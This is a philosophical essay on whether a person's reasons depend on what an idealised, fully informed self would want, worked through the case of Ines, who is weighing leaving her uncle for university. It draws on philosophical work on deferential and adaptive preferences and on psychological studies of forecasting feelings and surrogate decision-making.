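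Enoch concedes that some subjectivists are in a better position to justify idealising. They admit that ordinary thinking about value assumes an independent truth, but they hold that there is no such truth and propose idealised attitudes as the best replacement. Sobel notes that many of the view's best-known defenders, including Brandt, Railton and Williams, offered it as such a replacement, so the concession considerably weakens Enoch's conclusion. These subjectivists still have to explain why they chose idealised attitudes as the replacement.

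### A perfect forecast

Sobel answers that a desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for the option as the person wrongly imagines it, not for the option itself. Sobel thinks idealising is meant to correct the picture by giving the person what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we could clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. We can design this test without knowing which flavour she will prefer or assuming that one is objectively her favourite. We are trying to show her what each flavour tastes like, which is not a fact about value. Similarly, the ideal Ines needs to know what university is like so that her desires respond to university itself.

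Sobel also doubts that subjectivists idealise to get the answers they already wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed self would want, and someone rigging a theory would be unlikely to choose a standard whose results are so hard to know. On this point, Ines's failure to imagine her adviser's choice helps the adviser's defenders.

Sobel also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point for a subjectivist. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream may not want it, even though she would love it. It would be odd for her to feel alienated from it merely because she did not know she would like it. Visitors who ask local people where to eat are not afraid of the desires they will form when they hear the answer. But people do sometimes feel alienated from desires they actually have, so a theory that gives authority to all actual desires will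 not prevent alienation.

This is a good reply to Enoch, but it justifies less idealisation than the advice model usually involves. Suppose we score each of Ines's options out of ten for closeness to her family and for learning. Ines weights closeness at 70% and learning at 30%, while her adviser has come to weight them at 40% and 60%.

| | Closeness | Learning | Total by Ines's weights | Total by her adviser's weights |
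|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at home | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Leaving, as Ines pictures it | 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Leaving, if she could visit most weekends | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Leaving, if she could visit once a month | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

If Ines could in fact visit most weekends, she was wrong to expect that leaving would cut her off. With the correct figures, leaving scores 6.9 and staying 6.2 on her own weights, and the adviser has only told her something about what she already cares about. If she could visit only once a month, staying scores 6.2 and leaving 5.5 on her own weights, even with the correct figures. The adviser still recommends leaving, but only because she values learning more than Ines does. Sobel's rationale explains why Ines should want the correct figures, but not why she should adopt the adviser's weights.

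A defender might say that the adviser's weights also come from a better forecast, since nobody who knew what studying was like would give it only 30%. That may be true, because what an experience is like depends partly on how the person evaluates it, as Elijah Millgram's reader of Yeats discovered. The scores and weights are therefore less separate than they appear in the table. But studying may also have changed the adviser in ways unrelated to accuracy, as a job in a bank can make someone fonder of money. Ines cannot tell which of these has happened if she is given only the verdict and not the grounds for it.

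Sobel mentions another rationale, that informed desires are more rational because reasoning has corrected them as far as it can. He sets it aside because Williams and David Lewis did not require complete information. Williams's own explanation was that every rational deliberator has a general interest in being correctly informed. That interest gives most people a reason to respect their better-informed selves, but it is only one interest among others, and someone who preferred a comfortable illusion might give it little weight.

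Sobel's reply did not persuade Enoch, who wrote a rejoinder called *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked the different roles it can play. On Dorsey's account, only what a person actually values can be good for her. We idealise to find out what she values, by asking which of her present attitudes would survive if she properly considered what their objects might be like and made the attitudes minimally coherent. The man with the glass of petrol has a favourable attitude to drinking it, but he would lose that attitude if he considered what was in the glass, so he doesn't value drinking it.

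Dorsey's version keeps the adviser from adding new concerns, which largely answers Rosati. But it also implies that if Ines has no favourable attitude to studying now, studying cannot be good for her in itself, even if she would love it within a week. The advice to try butter pecan can then be justified only by something broader that the person already values, such as eating things she enjoys.

### Doing without the ideal self

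A subjectivist could also stop idealising. Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, describes his earlier argument that subjectivists about well-being need not count only the attitudes a person would have if she were fully informed or rational. Lin himself rejects subjectivism, mainly because he thinks it has implausible implications for newborn babies.

Most theories of this kind can handle the petrol case because they count only *basic* desires, the things a person wants for their own sake. If every actual desire counted, the man's desire to drink what is in the glass would mean that drinking it would do him some good, and he would have a reason to do it. But his basic desire is presumably for the taste of gin, so these theories give the right result without improving him. The facts about the glass still matter, since they determine whether drinking from it would give him what he wants.

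Enoch asks why only some actual desires should count. The question has a good answer in the petrol case, at least. The man wants the liquid only because he wants gin, so counting both desires would be double counting.

The problem is worse when a basic desire rests on a mistake. Suppose Ines wants to be an engineer for its own sake, but only because she has a romantic and completely false picture of the work. Getting the job would satisfy her basic desire. A theorist who rejects idealisation must then either count the job as good for her, at least until she stops wanting it, or say that she really wants something else, such as exciting work. The second answer is often true, but a theorist who gives it every time is still idealising her.

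Another worry is that people adapt their desires to bad circumstances. Ines may want so little for herself because nobody ever offered her more. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that such cases count against idealising, though they seem to be a strong reason for it. Lemaire thinks it is a mistake to erase or replace these preferences by appealing to ideal conditions, and that an unidealised theory can still explain why satisfying them isn't all that matters for the person's well-being. The explanation might be that a woman who has learned to want little could still come to want more, and would benefit from getting it.

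Lin has explored a theory of reasons, as opposed to well-being, on which future desires count as well as present ones. This would replace Ines's imaginary adviser with a future self who may really exist. But what that future self wants depends on what Ines does now. She may come to want a career in engineering if she leaves, or only to be a good carer if she stays. Lin recognises that such a theory needs a way to determine which possible future desires count now, and he thinks a similar problem arises for an important class of idealising theories.

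### Whose verdict is it?

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, goes further than any of these philosophers in questioning the adviser's authority, although idealising subjectivism had been something like his best guess about the nature of value. He begins with an imaginary robot that has the goal of making paperclips written into its design. We could make this robot cleverer and check that it still had the same goal. Human beings have no goal written into their design in this way, only a jumble of desires, habits and intuitions. Idealising subjectivists say that a person's values are whatever comes out when we idealise this jumble. On this view, we cannot check whether the process preserved her values, because its result defines them.

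Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which perform computations the being cannot explain to the original Carlsmith. The being says it is a bit like happiness, and also mentions abstract jazz. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and the being warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he became this being, but he cannot tell from this whether the being has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

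The same point applies in a more ordinary case, where an altruist learns that a certain novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but would turn her into an egoist. If her ideal self has read everything, it has read this novel. She now thinks the book would brainwash her, but after reading it she would think it had enlightened her. To settle which view is right, we need to know which changes count as improvements.

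Carlsmith considers three possible sources of an answer. One is the facts alone, and full information does prevent mistakes like drinking petrol. But idealisers also want full information to resolve conflicts between a person's basic aims. If the facts we know cannot settle what to want for its own sake, it is hard to see how more facts of the same kind could.

We could instead idealise the person in whatever way her actual attitudes favour. Then her opinions about idealisation could never be mistaken, although they seem as fallible as her other opinions. They may also conflict. Ines partly trusts calm reflection, but she also partly thinks she is most honest with herself when her uncle is in the next room.

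The remaining option is to let her idealised attitudes decide, but this is circular unless we already know how to idealise her. An ideal self's approval of the process that produced it is not enough either, because a process that brainwashed someone into caring only about paperclips could easily make her grateful for the brainwashing.

Carlsmith concludes that idealised values cannot serve as a fixed authority, and that people who keep looking for one misunderstand their position. Suppose Ines should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has it. Then she should do whatever she would do in exactly this situation. But she is already in this situation and is still asking what to do. At some point she has to choose without trying to match a choice that already exists. Carlsmith thinks such choices partly create the self whose verdict a person accepts, and that people have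 to make them throughout reflection, not only at the end.

A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject this self, along with the parts of him that would have produced it. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you", he writes. Ideal selves can still advise, and Carlsmith would often listen to one, particularly if it were not too far beyond his understanding. One reader suggested idealising in small steps, with each improved self approving the next. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to defer to this process, though neither he nor the reader takes it to define what is good.

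Idealising subjectivists hold that the ideal self's attitudes make it true that Ines has a reason to go. Carlsmith gives up the ideal-self test in this form. He treats those attitudes as further facts about her, and she has to decide how to respond to them. He calls his position closer to existentialism.

An obvious objection is that Ines can now do whatever she likes. If she rejects the verdict because she is afraid of being a beginner, and this choice helps create the self she answers to, it is hard to say what she has done wrong. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how such choices differ from arbitrary ones, although he notes that the chooser is not indifferent between her options, whereas someone picking between identical tins is.

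The objection has less force where Ines already has relevant aims or standards of her own. Carlsmith still accepts that people can be mistaken about how to get what they value, so he can say that the petrol drinker is wrong. He can say the same of Ines if she stays to be close to her family and leaving would not have made her less close to them. If she despises decisions made out of fear, she can also criticise her own refusal by that standard. But if she would have to value learning twice as much before the advice made sense to her, and no ideal of hers favours that change, she can turn it down without making either kind of mistake.

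Rosati's proposal is less radical. As Sobel describes it, a person's good depends on what she would want under idealised conditions that she finds authoritative, at least when sober and aware. Ines might accept the judgement of a self who had spent a year at university, but not one who had lived ten thousand lives. This keeps the test but gives her some control over it. It also faces the problem Carlsmith raised about actual attitudes, because Ines could be wrong about which conditions to trust. If she refused to trust any self who had lived away from home, no adviser who knew what leaving was like could tell her to go.

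## What if she must change before she can see the reason?

Ines at least takes her own wishes seriously enough to wonder about university. Some people give their own wishes so little weight that they would hardly ask such a question. The best-known example is the deferential wife, whom Thomas Hill described in a 1973 essay on servility. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and moves to a new city so that he can have a better job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She loves him, but love does not fully explain her behaviour, and she does not defer to him in some matters so that he will defer to her in others. She is happy, and proud to serve him.

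In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett makes the example harder by assuming that nobody threatens the woman and that she is not making the best of bad options. She would defer even if she could leave without losing money or reputation. Garnett admits that this is unrealistic, since many women in unequal relationships do face bad options, but the assumption separates the woman's values from her circumstances.

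Suppose the wife now has full information, including what it would be like to have work she enjoyed and friends she had chosen. But this information concerns her own good, which she counts for little, so her fully informed self might still want her to go on as before. Unlike Ines, who could not work out what her ideal self wanted, the wife may get a clear answer from hers, but many people would think it the wrong one.

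Looking for the wife's truer self does not help. Garnett points out that she may have reflected on her deference and approved of it, and that she may have acquired it the way other people acquire their values. Human psychology is so flexible that almost any attitude can belong to someone's deepest self, which Garnett calls the problem of the plastic self.

In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill recalls suggesting that servile people fail to appreciate their equal basic rights, either because they are unaware of their equal status or because they value it less than they should. Information could help those who are unaware. But a woman who undervalues her status may already know that she has the same rights as her husband, and reply that she doesn't much care about them.

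### What information leaves out

In *Impossible Dreams*, Babbitt (1996) objects that taking a person's deepest aims as given assumes she has a kind of integrity and self-respect that an unjust society may deny to some people. It may be rational for them to transform their deepest aims instead of realising them.

Babbitt also argues that some of the knowledge such a person needs cannot be stated as propositions. It consists partly of attitudes and ways of behaving, which she may be able to acquire only through new relationships and commitments. The wife might sincerely agree that her opinions matter as much as her husband's, yet have no idea how to hold on to one when he frowns. She might not even notice that she disagrees with him. She could learn to notice by spending time with friends who ask what she thinks and wait for an answer.

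A defender of the ideal-self test could reply that the ideal self has had all the relevant experiences, including these friendships. But if the friendships gave the ideal self a sense of her own importance, they changed her as well as informing her, and the defender has conceded Babbitt's point. The defender must also say which experiences the ideal self should have, since twenty years in a community that prizes obedience would also teach her a lot but might make her more deferential.

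### Adding equal worth

Anita Superson's *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) uses the problem to object to full-information theories. Superson argues that a woman's slavish desires can survive full information even if she is free of psychosis.

Deformed desires arise from oppression or a lack of options and serve the person badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* describes three distinguishing features. People form these desires in response to unjust social conditions. Satisfying them mainly benefits an unjust social order, although the person may also benefit in the short run. And they typically involve deception about what she truly wants or what is good for her. A test that supplies facts may remove the deception, but it has no obvious way to remove a desire merely because of where it came from or whom it benefits.

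Superson therefore adds a condition inspired by Kant, who held that all persons have equal dignity. The very features that make a desire deformed make it irrational for an agent who appreciates her equal worth to adopt it. Fitted to the advice model, the addition gives:

- A has a reason to φ *if and only if* A+, who knows the facts, reasons without error *and appreciates A's equal worth*, would want A to φ.

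This handles the case of the deferential wife. An adviser who appreciated the wife's equal worth would not want her to treat her friendships as insignificant beside her husband's career. The adviser could still want her to make sacrifices for him, as people who regard themselves as equals often do for each other.

Whether the test is still subjectivist depends on why the adviser must appreciate the wife's equal worth. One possible explanation is that the wife's own motivational set already supports it. She may believe that anyone with intrinsic worth should respect themselves, and be mistaken only about whether she has such worth. Sound deliberation could then lead her from that belief to self-respect, and Williams could agree that she has a reason to seek it. But this explanation fails for a wife without that belief.

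Superson's condition might instead be a requirement of rationality that applies to everyone, whatever they want. The ideal self's attitudes would still determine the wife's reasons, roughly as in Smith's theory. But we would need an argument that a contented, well-informed and consistent woman is irrational. The encyclopedia also raises the feminist objection that calling her irrational blames the victim for what her society taught her.

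The remaining explanation is that the wife has equal worth, and an adviser who missed this would be missing something true. Many people find this the most natural reading, but accepting it means giving up idealising subjectivism. Her equal worth would itself count against her deference, and the adviser's wishes would only reflect that. So without the Kantian argument about rationality, it is hard to see how Superson's condition could both be subjectivist and cover every deferential wife.

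Garnett criticises the wife's life in another way, by looking at her relationship with her husband. The wife treats his desires as weighty reasons, whatever they are, and so lets him rule her. Garnett thinks she may still choose this life autonomously, even though it leaves her with less autonomy. This explains what is troubling about her situation without finding a mistake in her reasoning, so correcting her reasoning might not change her mind.

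### Bad desires or bad options?

Philosophers may have overestimated how many such people there are. Baber (2017) argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that most of the women in this literature are choosing sensibly among bad options. Baber discusses two women whom the philosopher Martha Nussbaum interviewed in India. One, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln for very low wages and did not protest. Nussbaum thought she lacked a sense of herself as someone with rights. Baber replies that Jayamma had seen how life went for women like her, saw no point in getting upset about what she could not change, and would gladly have taken a better job.

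Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Baber thinks she ranked her options like this:

1. a home, without beatings
2. a home, with occasional beatings
3. no home, and no beatings

Vasanti stayed as long as she believed that only the second and third options were available. When she discovered that her family would take her back, she chose the first. Her ranking of the options had not changed, so she had needed a better option and the knowledge that it existed rather than a transformation.

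Baber reads some survey results in the same way. The share of Nigerian women who said that a husband could be justified in beating his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39% to 10% over a similar period. Research in several African countries found that secondary education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of which women rejected the practice. Baber suggests that many of the women who accepted it were reporting the local rules, and that women learned through education that people elsewhere live by different ones. This is plausible, but several years at school can also change what a girl expects for herself, so the figures fit Babbitt's account about as well.

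Baber's argument shows that we cannot infer a deformed desire from a bad choice. It is a weaker answer to Superson, because Baber defines a preference as what a rational agent would choose after due deliberation with all the relevant information, which is itself an informed-desire test. That test gives the right result for Vasanti, but Garnett's deferential wife would pass it and continue to defer. According to the encyclopedia, Baber held in 2007 that getting what we want is good for us however we came to want it. If so, Baber seems committed to saying that deference is good for this wife, which is the conclusion Superson wanted to avoid.

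Baber accepts that people's preferences sometimes change under pressure, but thinks such changes are rare. In 1973, bank employees held hostage in Stockholm became attached to the robbers, and one begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with them. Unlike Vasanti, the hostages did not eagerly take the chance to escape.

Adapting to one's circumstances is not always a misfortune either. Donald Bruckner's example is Veronica, a talented tennis player who gradually realises that she will never reach the Olympics and comes to want local stardom instead. Bruckner thinks it is rational for her to keep the new preference if she endorses it on reflection. That seems right for Veronica, but the deferential wife also endorses her preferences.

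Elizabeth Sperry doubts that outsiders can reliably tell who is acting on a deformed desire. She describes six ways a choice can be related to such a desire, with different consequences for the person's autonomy, and argues that critics such as Superson cannot distinguish them without looking at how the person made the choice. For example, two women might both give up work to look after a parent. One has never supposed that she could refuse. The other resents that her family expects this only of daughters, but stays because she loves her father. An observer who knew only about the family's expectations would treat the two women alike.

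Sperry's objection is about how we know that a desire is deformed, so it does not show that no desires are deformed. But it is a good reason not to infer from a stranger's choice that her desires are deformed, and it applies to Ines.

### Learning to see the pattern

Some feminist philosophers think that people can acquire the missing standpoint through consciousness-raising, a practice that became widespread in the women's movement of the late 1960s and 1970s. Small groups of women met to compare experiences that each had treated as private, such as who did the housework or what happened in bed. When they found similarities, they looked for an explanation that fitted all their experiences. A woman who had thought herself ungrateful for being unhappy at home might conclude that her unhappiness came from how her society arranged marriage and work.

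Recent work in feminist philosophy describes this as a transformative experience in Paul's sense. It is epistemically transformative because a woman can learn things about herself and her society that she could not learn before, and because the group treats her as someone whose testimony counts. It is also personally transformative because she stops experiencing herself mainly through other people's eyes. On this view, she cannot get the same result by deferring to someone who has already changed, because her own outlook would stay the same.

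The comparison with Paul is not exact, because Mary cannot learn what red looks like from a book, while this account allows that someone may be able to raise her consciousness by reading a movement's texts once the movement has worked out its ideas. The account also holds that the change can be undone if she does not maintain it. Consciousness-raising therefore seems less like having a new sensation than like acquiring the concepts that Ines lacked when she mistook the student's geometry for a kind of rest. That is encouraging, because a person can begin to acquire concepts before she makes an irreversible choice.

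Philosophers often recommend reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting one's principles and one's judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Sally Haslanger argues that this is insufficient under conditions of ideology, and that consciousness-raising can offer a shift of paradigm. The deferential wife's principles and judgements, for example, may already fit together very well, so theories that idealise a person by making her attitudes more coherent would have little to correct.

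Haslanger also doesn't think it is enough to collect the views of a wider range of people and take them at face value. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, similarly says that a critical standpoint should interpret the beliefs of marginalised people without carelessly accepting them. If the wife says she is content, this is evidence about her life, but we can still ask what she is comparing it with.

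### Conversion and aspiration

Williams demanded that Owen Wingrave's family show how correct deliberation could bring him to want to enlist. McDowell, in *Might there be external reasons?*, answers that a believer in external reasons can reject this demand. She has to say that the person would come to see the matter correctly, but she need not say that deliberation would get him there.

McDowell is thinking of upbringing. Children learn to see cruelty as a reason to stop before they can follow an argument about it, and an argument may not help an adult who missed this training. He might need something more like a conversion, which changes what moves him without drawing on motives he already had, but can let him correctly see a reason that was there all along.

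This shows that Williams's argument is incomplete, because learning to see a reason is different from deducing it from one's present motives. But a conversion doesn't by itself prove that the convert now sees a real reason. Saul, who had persecuted Christians, joined them after a vision on the road to Damascus. His sincerity shows that his motives changed, but not whether he now saw correctly. McDowell can agree, since on his view the reason does not depend on anyone being converted to it.

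Few people can decide to have a vision, however, so a theory that relied on sudden conversions would do little to help the deferential wife. Agnes Callard's 2018 book *Aspiration* describes a more gradual change in which the person takes an active part. Callard's example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to value classical music. She does not yet value it as a music lover does, or she would not need the class. But she isn't indifferent to it, and she would be missing the point if she only wanted the credits.

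Callard says that such a student acts on a *proleptic* reason, one that anticipates a value she knows she cannot yet fully grasp. She treats the person she is trying to become as the one who would understand why the effort was worthwhile. She may also rely on more ordinary motives, such as wanting a good grade, because her love of music is not yet strong enough to get her through a long symphony.

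Callard's account gives a person something to do when she cannot imagine her ideal self's choice. The student can listen to music, notice a little more each time, and revise her idea of what she is looking for, without working out in advance how much she will value music. The ideal self is also less of an alien authority, because the student has chosen to become more like her and learns more about her along the way.

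Aspiration doesn't help someone who has no inkling of the value. The deferential wife cannot aspire to have interests of her own if the idea doesn't appeal to her. Something would first have to make it appealing, perhaps a friend's example or an afternoon she unexpectedly enjoyed. She could then aspire to have such interests, though she would still need some assurance that they were worth having.

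### Improvement or indoctrination?

Suppose a deferential wife joins a discussion group, leaves her husband and says that she was blind before. Her independent sister joins a strict religious community, learns to defer to her new husband in everything and says the same. Like Carlsmith's altruist after reading the novel, each sister now endorses an outlook that would have horrified her before. So if we think that only the first sister improved, we can't base that judgment on the sisters' present or former opinions.

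We might look at how the changes came about. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, which treats conversion as a broad change in someone's way of thinking, holds that whether a conversion can be justified depends partly on its mechanism. The Stockholm hostages changed under threat and in isolation, so we have good reason to distrust the result. We would trust the first sister's change more if her group let members disagree and leave. But discussion groups can shame dissenters too, and most parents teach honesty with more pressure than argument. A bad mechanism should make us suspicious, but it doesn't settle whether the new outlook is mistaken.

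Perhaps an improved person understands more than she did before. *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* compares consciousness-raising to the training that makes someone an expert. A trained musician hears wrong notes that other people miss, and a recording can confirm that she is right. According to the recent work on transformation, a raised consciousness also gives a more complete picture of society. For example, some men's rights activists complain that courts favour mothers in custody cases, and blame feminism. A feminist can agree that the courts are biased but trace the bias to the traditional belief that women are naturally better at caring for children, a belief that also helps to explain why fathers do less of it.

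Completeness is a useful standard because we can check explanations like this one against evidence, but it has limits. A conspiracy theory can also seem to explain everything, and a group may decide for itself what counts as understanding. Liam Kofi Bright has raised a similar worry that if people must achieve a critical standpoint, dogmatic elites may settle in advance what counts as achieving it and exclude those who lack the approved knowledge. The deferential wife might also learn exactly why women defer to men and still be glad to do it.

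Andrea Westlund proposes that a person's commitments are her own if she is prepared to answer criticism of them, from other people or in her own thinking. The deferential wife fails this test because she has no real answer when someone asks why her husband's preferences matter more than hers. But a committed anti-feminist passes if she takes the question seriously and cites the Bible to defend her deference. A sister who could only repeat slogans would fail, but if both sisters could defend their commitments, both would pass.

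The sisters do differ in that the first now counts her own interests equally with other people's, while the second has stopped doing so. Superson's condition therefore distinguishes them, and Serene Khader's proposal might too. Khader proposes that we judge adaptive preferences by whether they are consistent with basic flourishing, which people from different cultures would define together in actual discussion. These standards give the verdict most of us want, but that verdict doesn't come from the sisters' idealised attitudes.

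A subjectivist who rejects such standards can say that each sister now has reasons to live as she does, provided her attitudes would survive idealisation. This view is consistent, but it makes "improvement" relative to each sister's outlook. Anyone who thinks the first sister has discovered something needs a standard of value that both sisters could get wrong.

### Is Ines's wish to stay deformed?

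Suppose Ines's brothers left home as soon as they could, and nobody thought to ask them to look after the uncle. Her wish to stay would then have one feature of a deformed desire, since it arose in an unfair arrangement that suits her brothers. But she may love her uncle as much as she says, and by Sperry's argument we cannot tell from the arrangement alone whether she does.

Baber's approach suggests asking what she would do if a carer her uncle liked could come every day. If she would leave at once, she has no deformed desire to stay. Her problem is a shortage of care for her uncle, and her brothers could help by paying for some.

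If she would stay anyway, she could ask herself what she would tell a brother who had the same offer and the same bond with their uncle. If she thinks he should go but she should stay, she may be valuing her own life less than his. This is not proof, because people can reasonably ask more of themselves than of others. But she can make this comparison at home, without imagining university.

If Ines tries to settle the matter by taking the trial term, the term may change the standard by which she judges it. On the earlier scores for a life in which she visits once a month, let *w* be the weight she gives to closeness to her family and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to learning:

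- staying: 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 6*w*
- leaving: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

The two lives score equally when *w* is 7/11, or about 64%. Ines now gives closeness a weight of 70%, so she favours staying. If one term lowered that to 60%, she would favour leaving by 6.0 to 5.6, even if she had learned nothing new about either life.

She would therefore do well to notice what changed her. She might have discovered that she could spend a whole afternoon absorbed in a problem, which she had never had the chance to do. Or she might have grown embarrassed about her family because her new friends joked about people who live at home. Both could lower *w* by the same amount, but she would have found out something about learning only in the first case. She could also write down before she leaves what she values about life with her uncle, and ask at the end of term whether she has found a reason to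 value it less or has merely stopped thinking about it.

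## Can other people tell her what she could not foresee?

Ines knows people who have left a family like hers, and they could tell her what the first month without anyone to look after was like. A student could tell her what the course costs and how often the trains run. Among the people who have known her since she was small, her cousin might predict how she would take to that life, and an old friend may have noticed things about her that she has missed. Her ideal self would know all this, so they can each give her evidence about what that self would want.

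The facts are the easiest to use because Ines can check them. The other kinds of help depend on how much people have in common and how well they know each other, and psychologists have tested both factors.

### Advice from a stranger

In 2009 Daniel Gilbert, a Harvard psychologist, and three colleagues published two experiments in *Science* on whether people should predict their feelings by imagining an event or by asking someone who has been through it. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes the first, in which 33 female undergraduates each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. (The abstract, reprinted in Bownds (2009), *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, gives the sample as 25.) Some of the women first saw the man's photograph and a profile he had written, while the others saw only another woman's report of how much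 she had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date and then received the information she had lacked, so they all went into the date knowing the same things. Predictions based on the other woman's report were off by about half as much as those based on the profile.

In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story that they believed someone would use to assign them one of three personality types. Half of them read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each. The other half made their predictions knowing only how one earlier student had felt about being given the worst type. The experimenters then gave everyone the worst type. Knowing the earlier student's reaction reduced the average prediction error by 63%.

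Most of the people asked did not expect this. In the first experiment, 75% of the women thought the profile would have given them the better prediction of the date they had just had, and 84% thought it would do so for a future date. A separate group of 63 students thought, by a wide margin, that the descriptions of the personality types would be more useful than another student's reaction.

According to a National Science Foundation summary, the same team later replicated the main result with a Korean sample and found that reports from friends were no more useful than reports from strangers, although people expected them to be more useful. Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting what we will like*, found that people also overrate their friends' advice. A friend's opinion about whether you will like something is sometimes no better a guide than whether somebody else liked it.

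Part of the benefit of the reports in the speed-dating experiment may have had little to do with the particular man. The women who used the profiles enjoyed their dates more than they had predicted. If people generally underestimate how nice short dates are, almost any honest report would have corrected that error. Ines may be making a common mistake about leaving home, and a report could help her correct it, but that correction would not tell her how she differs from most people.

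### Hearing the answer and discounting it

Gilbert's participants had to base their predictions on the other person's reaction because they had no other information. Ines can't put herself in that position because she already has a picture of university, and she will compare whatever people tell her with it.

In *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) tested how people predict their happiness with an illness when they have both a description of it and ratings from people who have it. In the first of five studies, 591 people imagined that a doctor had just diagnosed them with a serious illness, and predicted how happy they would be a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read about kidney disease and dialysis. Others learned only that ten people with the unnamed condition reported an average happiness of 6.5, a real figure from kidney patients. A third group received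 both.

| What they knew | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| The description of the illness | 3.83 |
| The description and the patients' rating | 4.36 |
| The patients' rating | 5.69 |

The rating helped, but much less when people could also picture the dialysis machine. Even those who had only the rating predicted they would be less happy than the patients were. In later studies, an average from 1,000 patients influenced people no more than an average from ten, though it is far better evidence of how patients generally feel.

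Walsh and Ayton could not observe how their respondents would react to having kidney disease, so they counted a prediction as accurate if it was close to the patients' own rating. This assumes that the respondents, nearly all of them students, would have reacted as the patients did. A student who expected to do worse than the average patient may have been right about herself. But if the respondents had good grounds for thinking themselves different, their predictions should not all have differed from the patients' rating in the same direction, and it is hard to see what grounds they could have had without knowing what the illness was.

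Arpaly blames most such errors on our trust in our own imaginations, and she gives an example from her own life. She is a night owl, and when people yawn at midnight she suspects that she is boring them. She knows that most people are tired by then, but after years of this she still can't quite believe it. Similarly, if a witness tells Ines that the guilt wears off by November, she might accept this and still plan as if it won't.

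### From a date to a degree

As Gilbert's team pointed out, asking someone else works better than imagining only when people differ fairly little and imagination errs a good deal. They argued that people differ less than they suppose, since nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and winning to losing. That may be true of how people react to an insulting personality test, but it isn't true of everything. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2015), in *You're special, but it doesn't matter if you're a greenhorn*, used ratings of 100 jokes by 14,000 people to see how well one person's tastes predict another's. When they used a randomly chosen person's ratings to predict which of two jokes somebody else would find funnier, the prediction was right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They note that this conflicts with the speed-dating result. No experiment has shown whether other people's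 reactions to leaving home predict one's own as well as they do for dates or as poorly as they do for jokes.

A date also leaves a woman's values much as they were, so she predicts her enjoyment and then rates it by roughly the same standard, within about an hour. A degree takes years and may change that standard. Gilbert's participants had to predict only their enjoyment, whereas Ines's ideal self would also care about what happens to her uncle.

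Gilbert told Harvard Magazine that the other person's experience also has to be recent, because people are very poor at remembering how happy they were. This is easy to arrange for a speed date. But a student who left home last autumn, though she remembers it well, doesn't yet know how leaving will turn out. Someone who left twenty years ago knows how it turned out but may have forgotten how miserable she was that first winter.

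### How well do relatives predict a choice?

Ines's cousin might skip the reports and tell her what she would want. The best evidence on such predictions comes from medicine. When a patient is too ill to decide, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen, which is called substituted judgment. This resembles the ideal-self test, except that the relative imagines the patient able to choose again but not improved in any other way.

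*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and the people who would decide for them. The patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their relatives, asked separately, predicted these answers. About 68% of the 19,526 pairs of answers matched, and this figure is often cited for how accurate relatives are. Relatives whom the patients had chosen did no better than relatives whom the law would appoint.

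A relative's guess can match a patient's choice without any knowledge of the patient, so being right about two-thirds of the time doesn't mean that relatives know two-thirds of what a patient wants. In a study of stroke treatment with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 relatives each predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment, and they were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always answering yes would have been more accurate.

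Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce. Here 97.5% of the relatives also answered yes. If they had given these answers at random, they would have agreed with the patients 95.13% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²), so

kappa = (0.96 − 0.9513) / (1 − 0.9513) ≈ 0.18

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When the question was whether the patient would join a certain kind of clinical trial, on which patients were much more divided, kappa was −0.02. The relatives' predictions were worthless precisely where a prediction would have been useful.

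Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, made a similar point by competing with the relatives. They wrote a crude rule from surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the relatives in 78.4%. The rule uses no information about the particular patient. (There are now proposals for machine predictors that do.)

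The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand improves predictions. The 2006 review found no benefit. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review (median agreement 71%), includes a 1994 study that linked earlier conversations to markedly better predictions. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such conversations may only make relatives less likely to say they don't know. If so, Ines should be a little wary of a cousin who has become more confident from talking to her.

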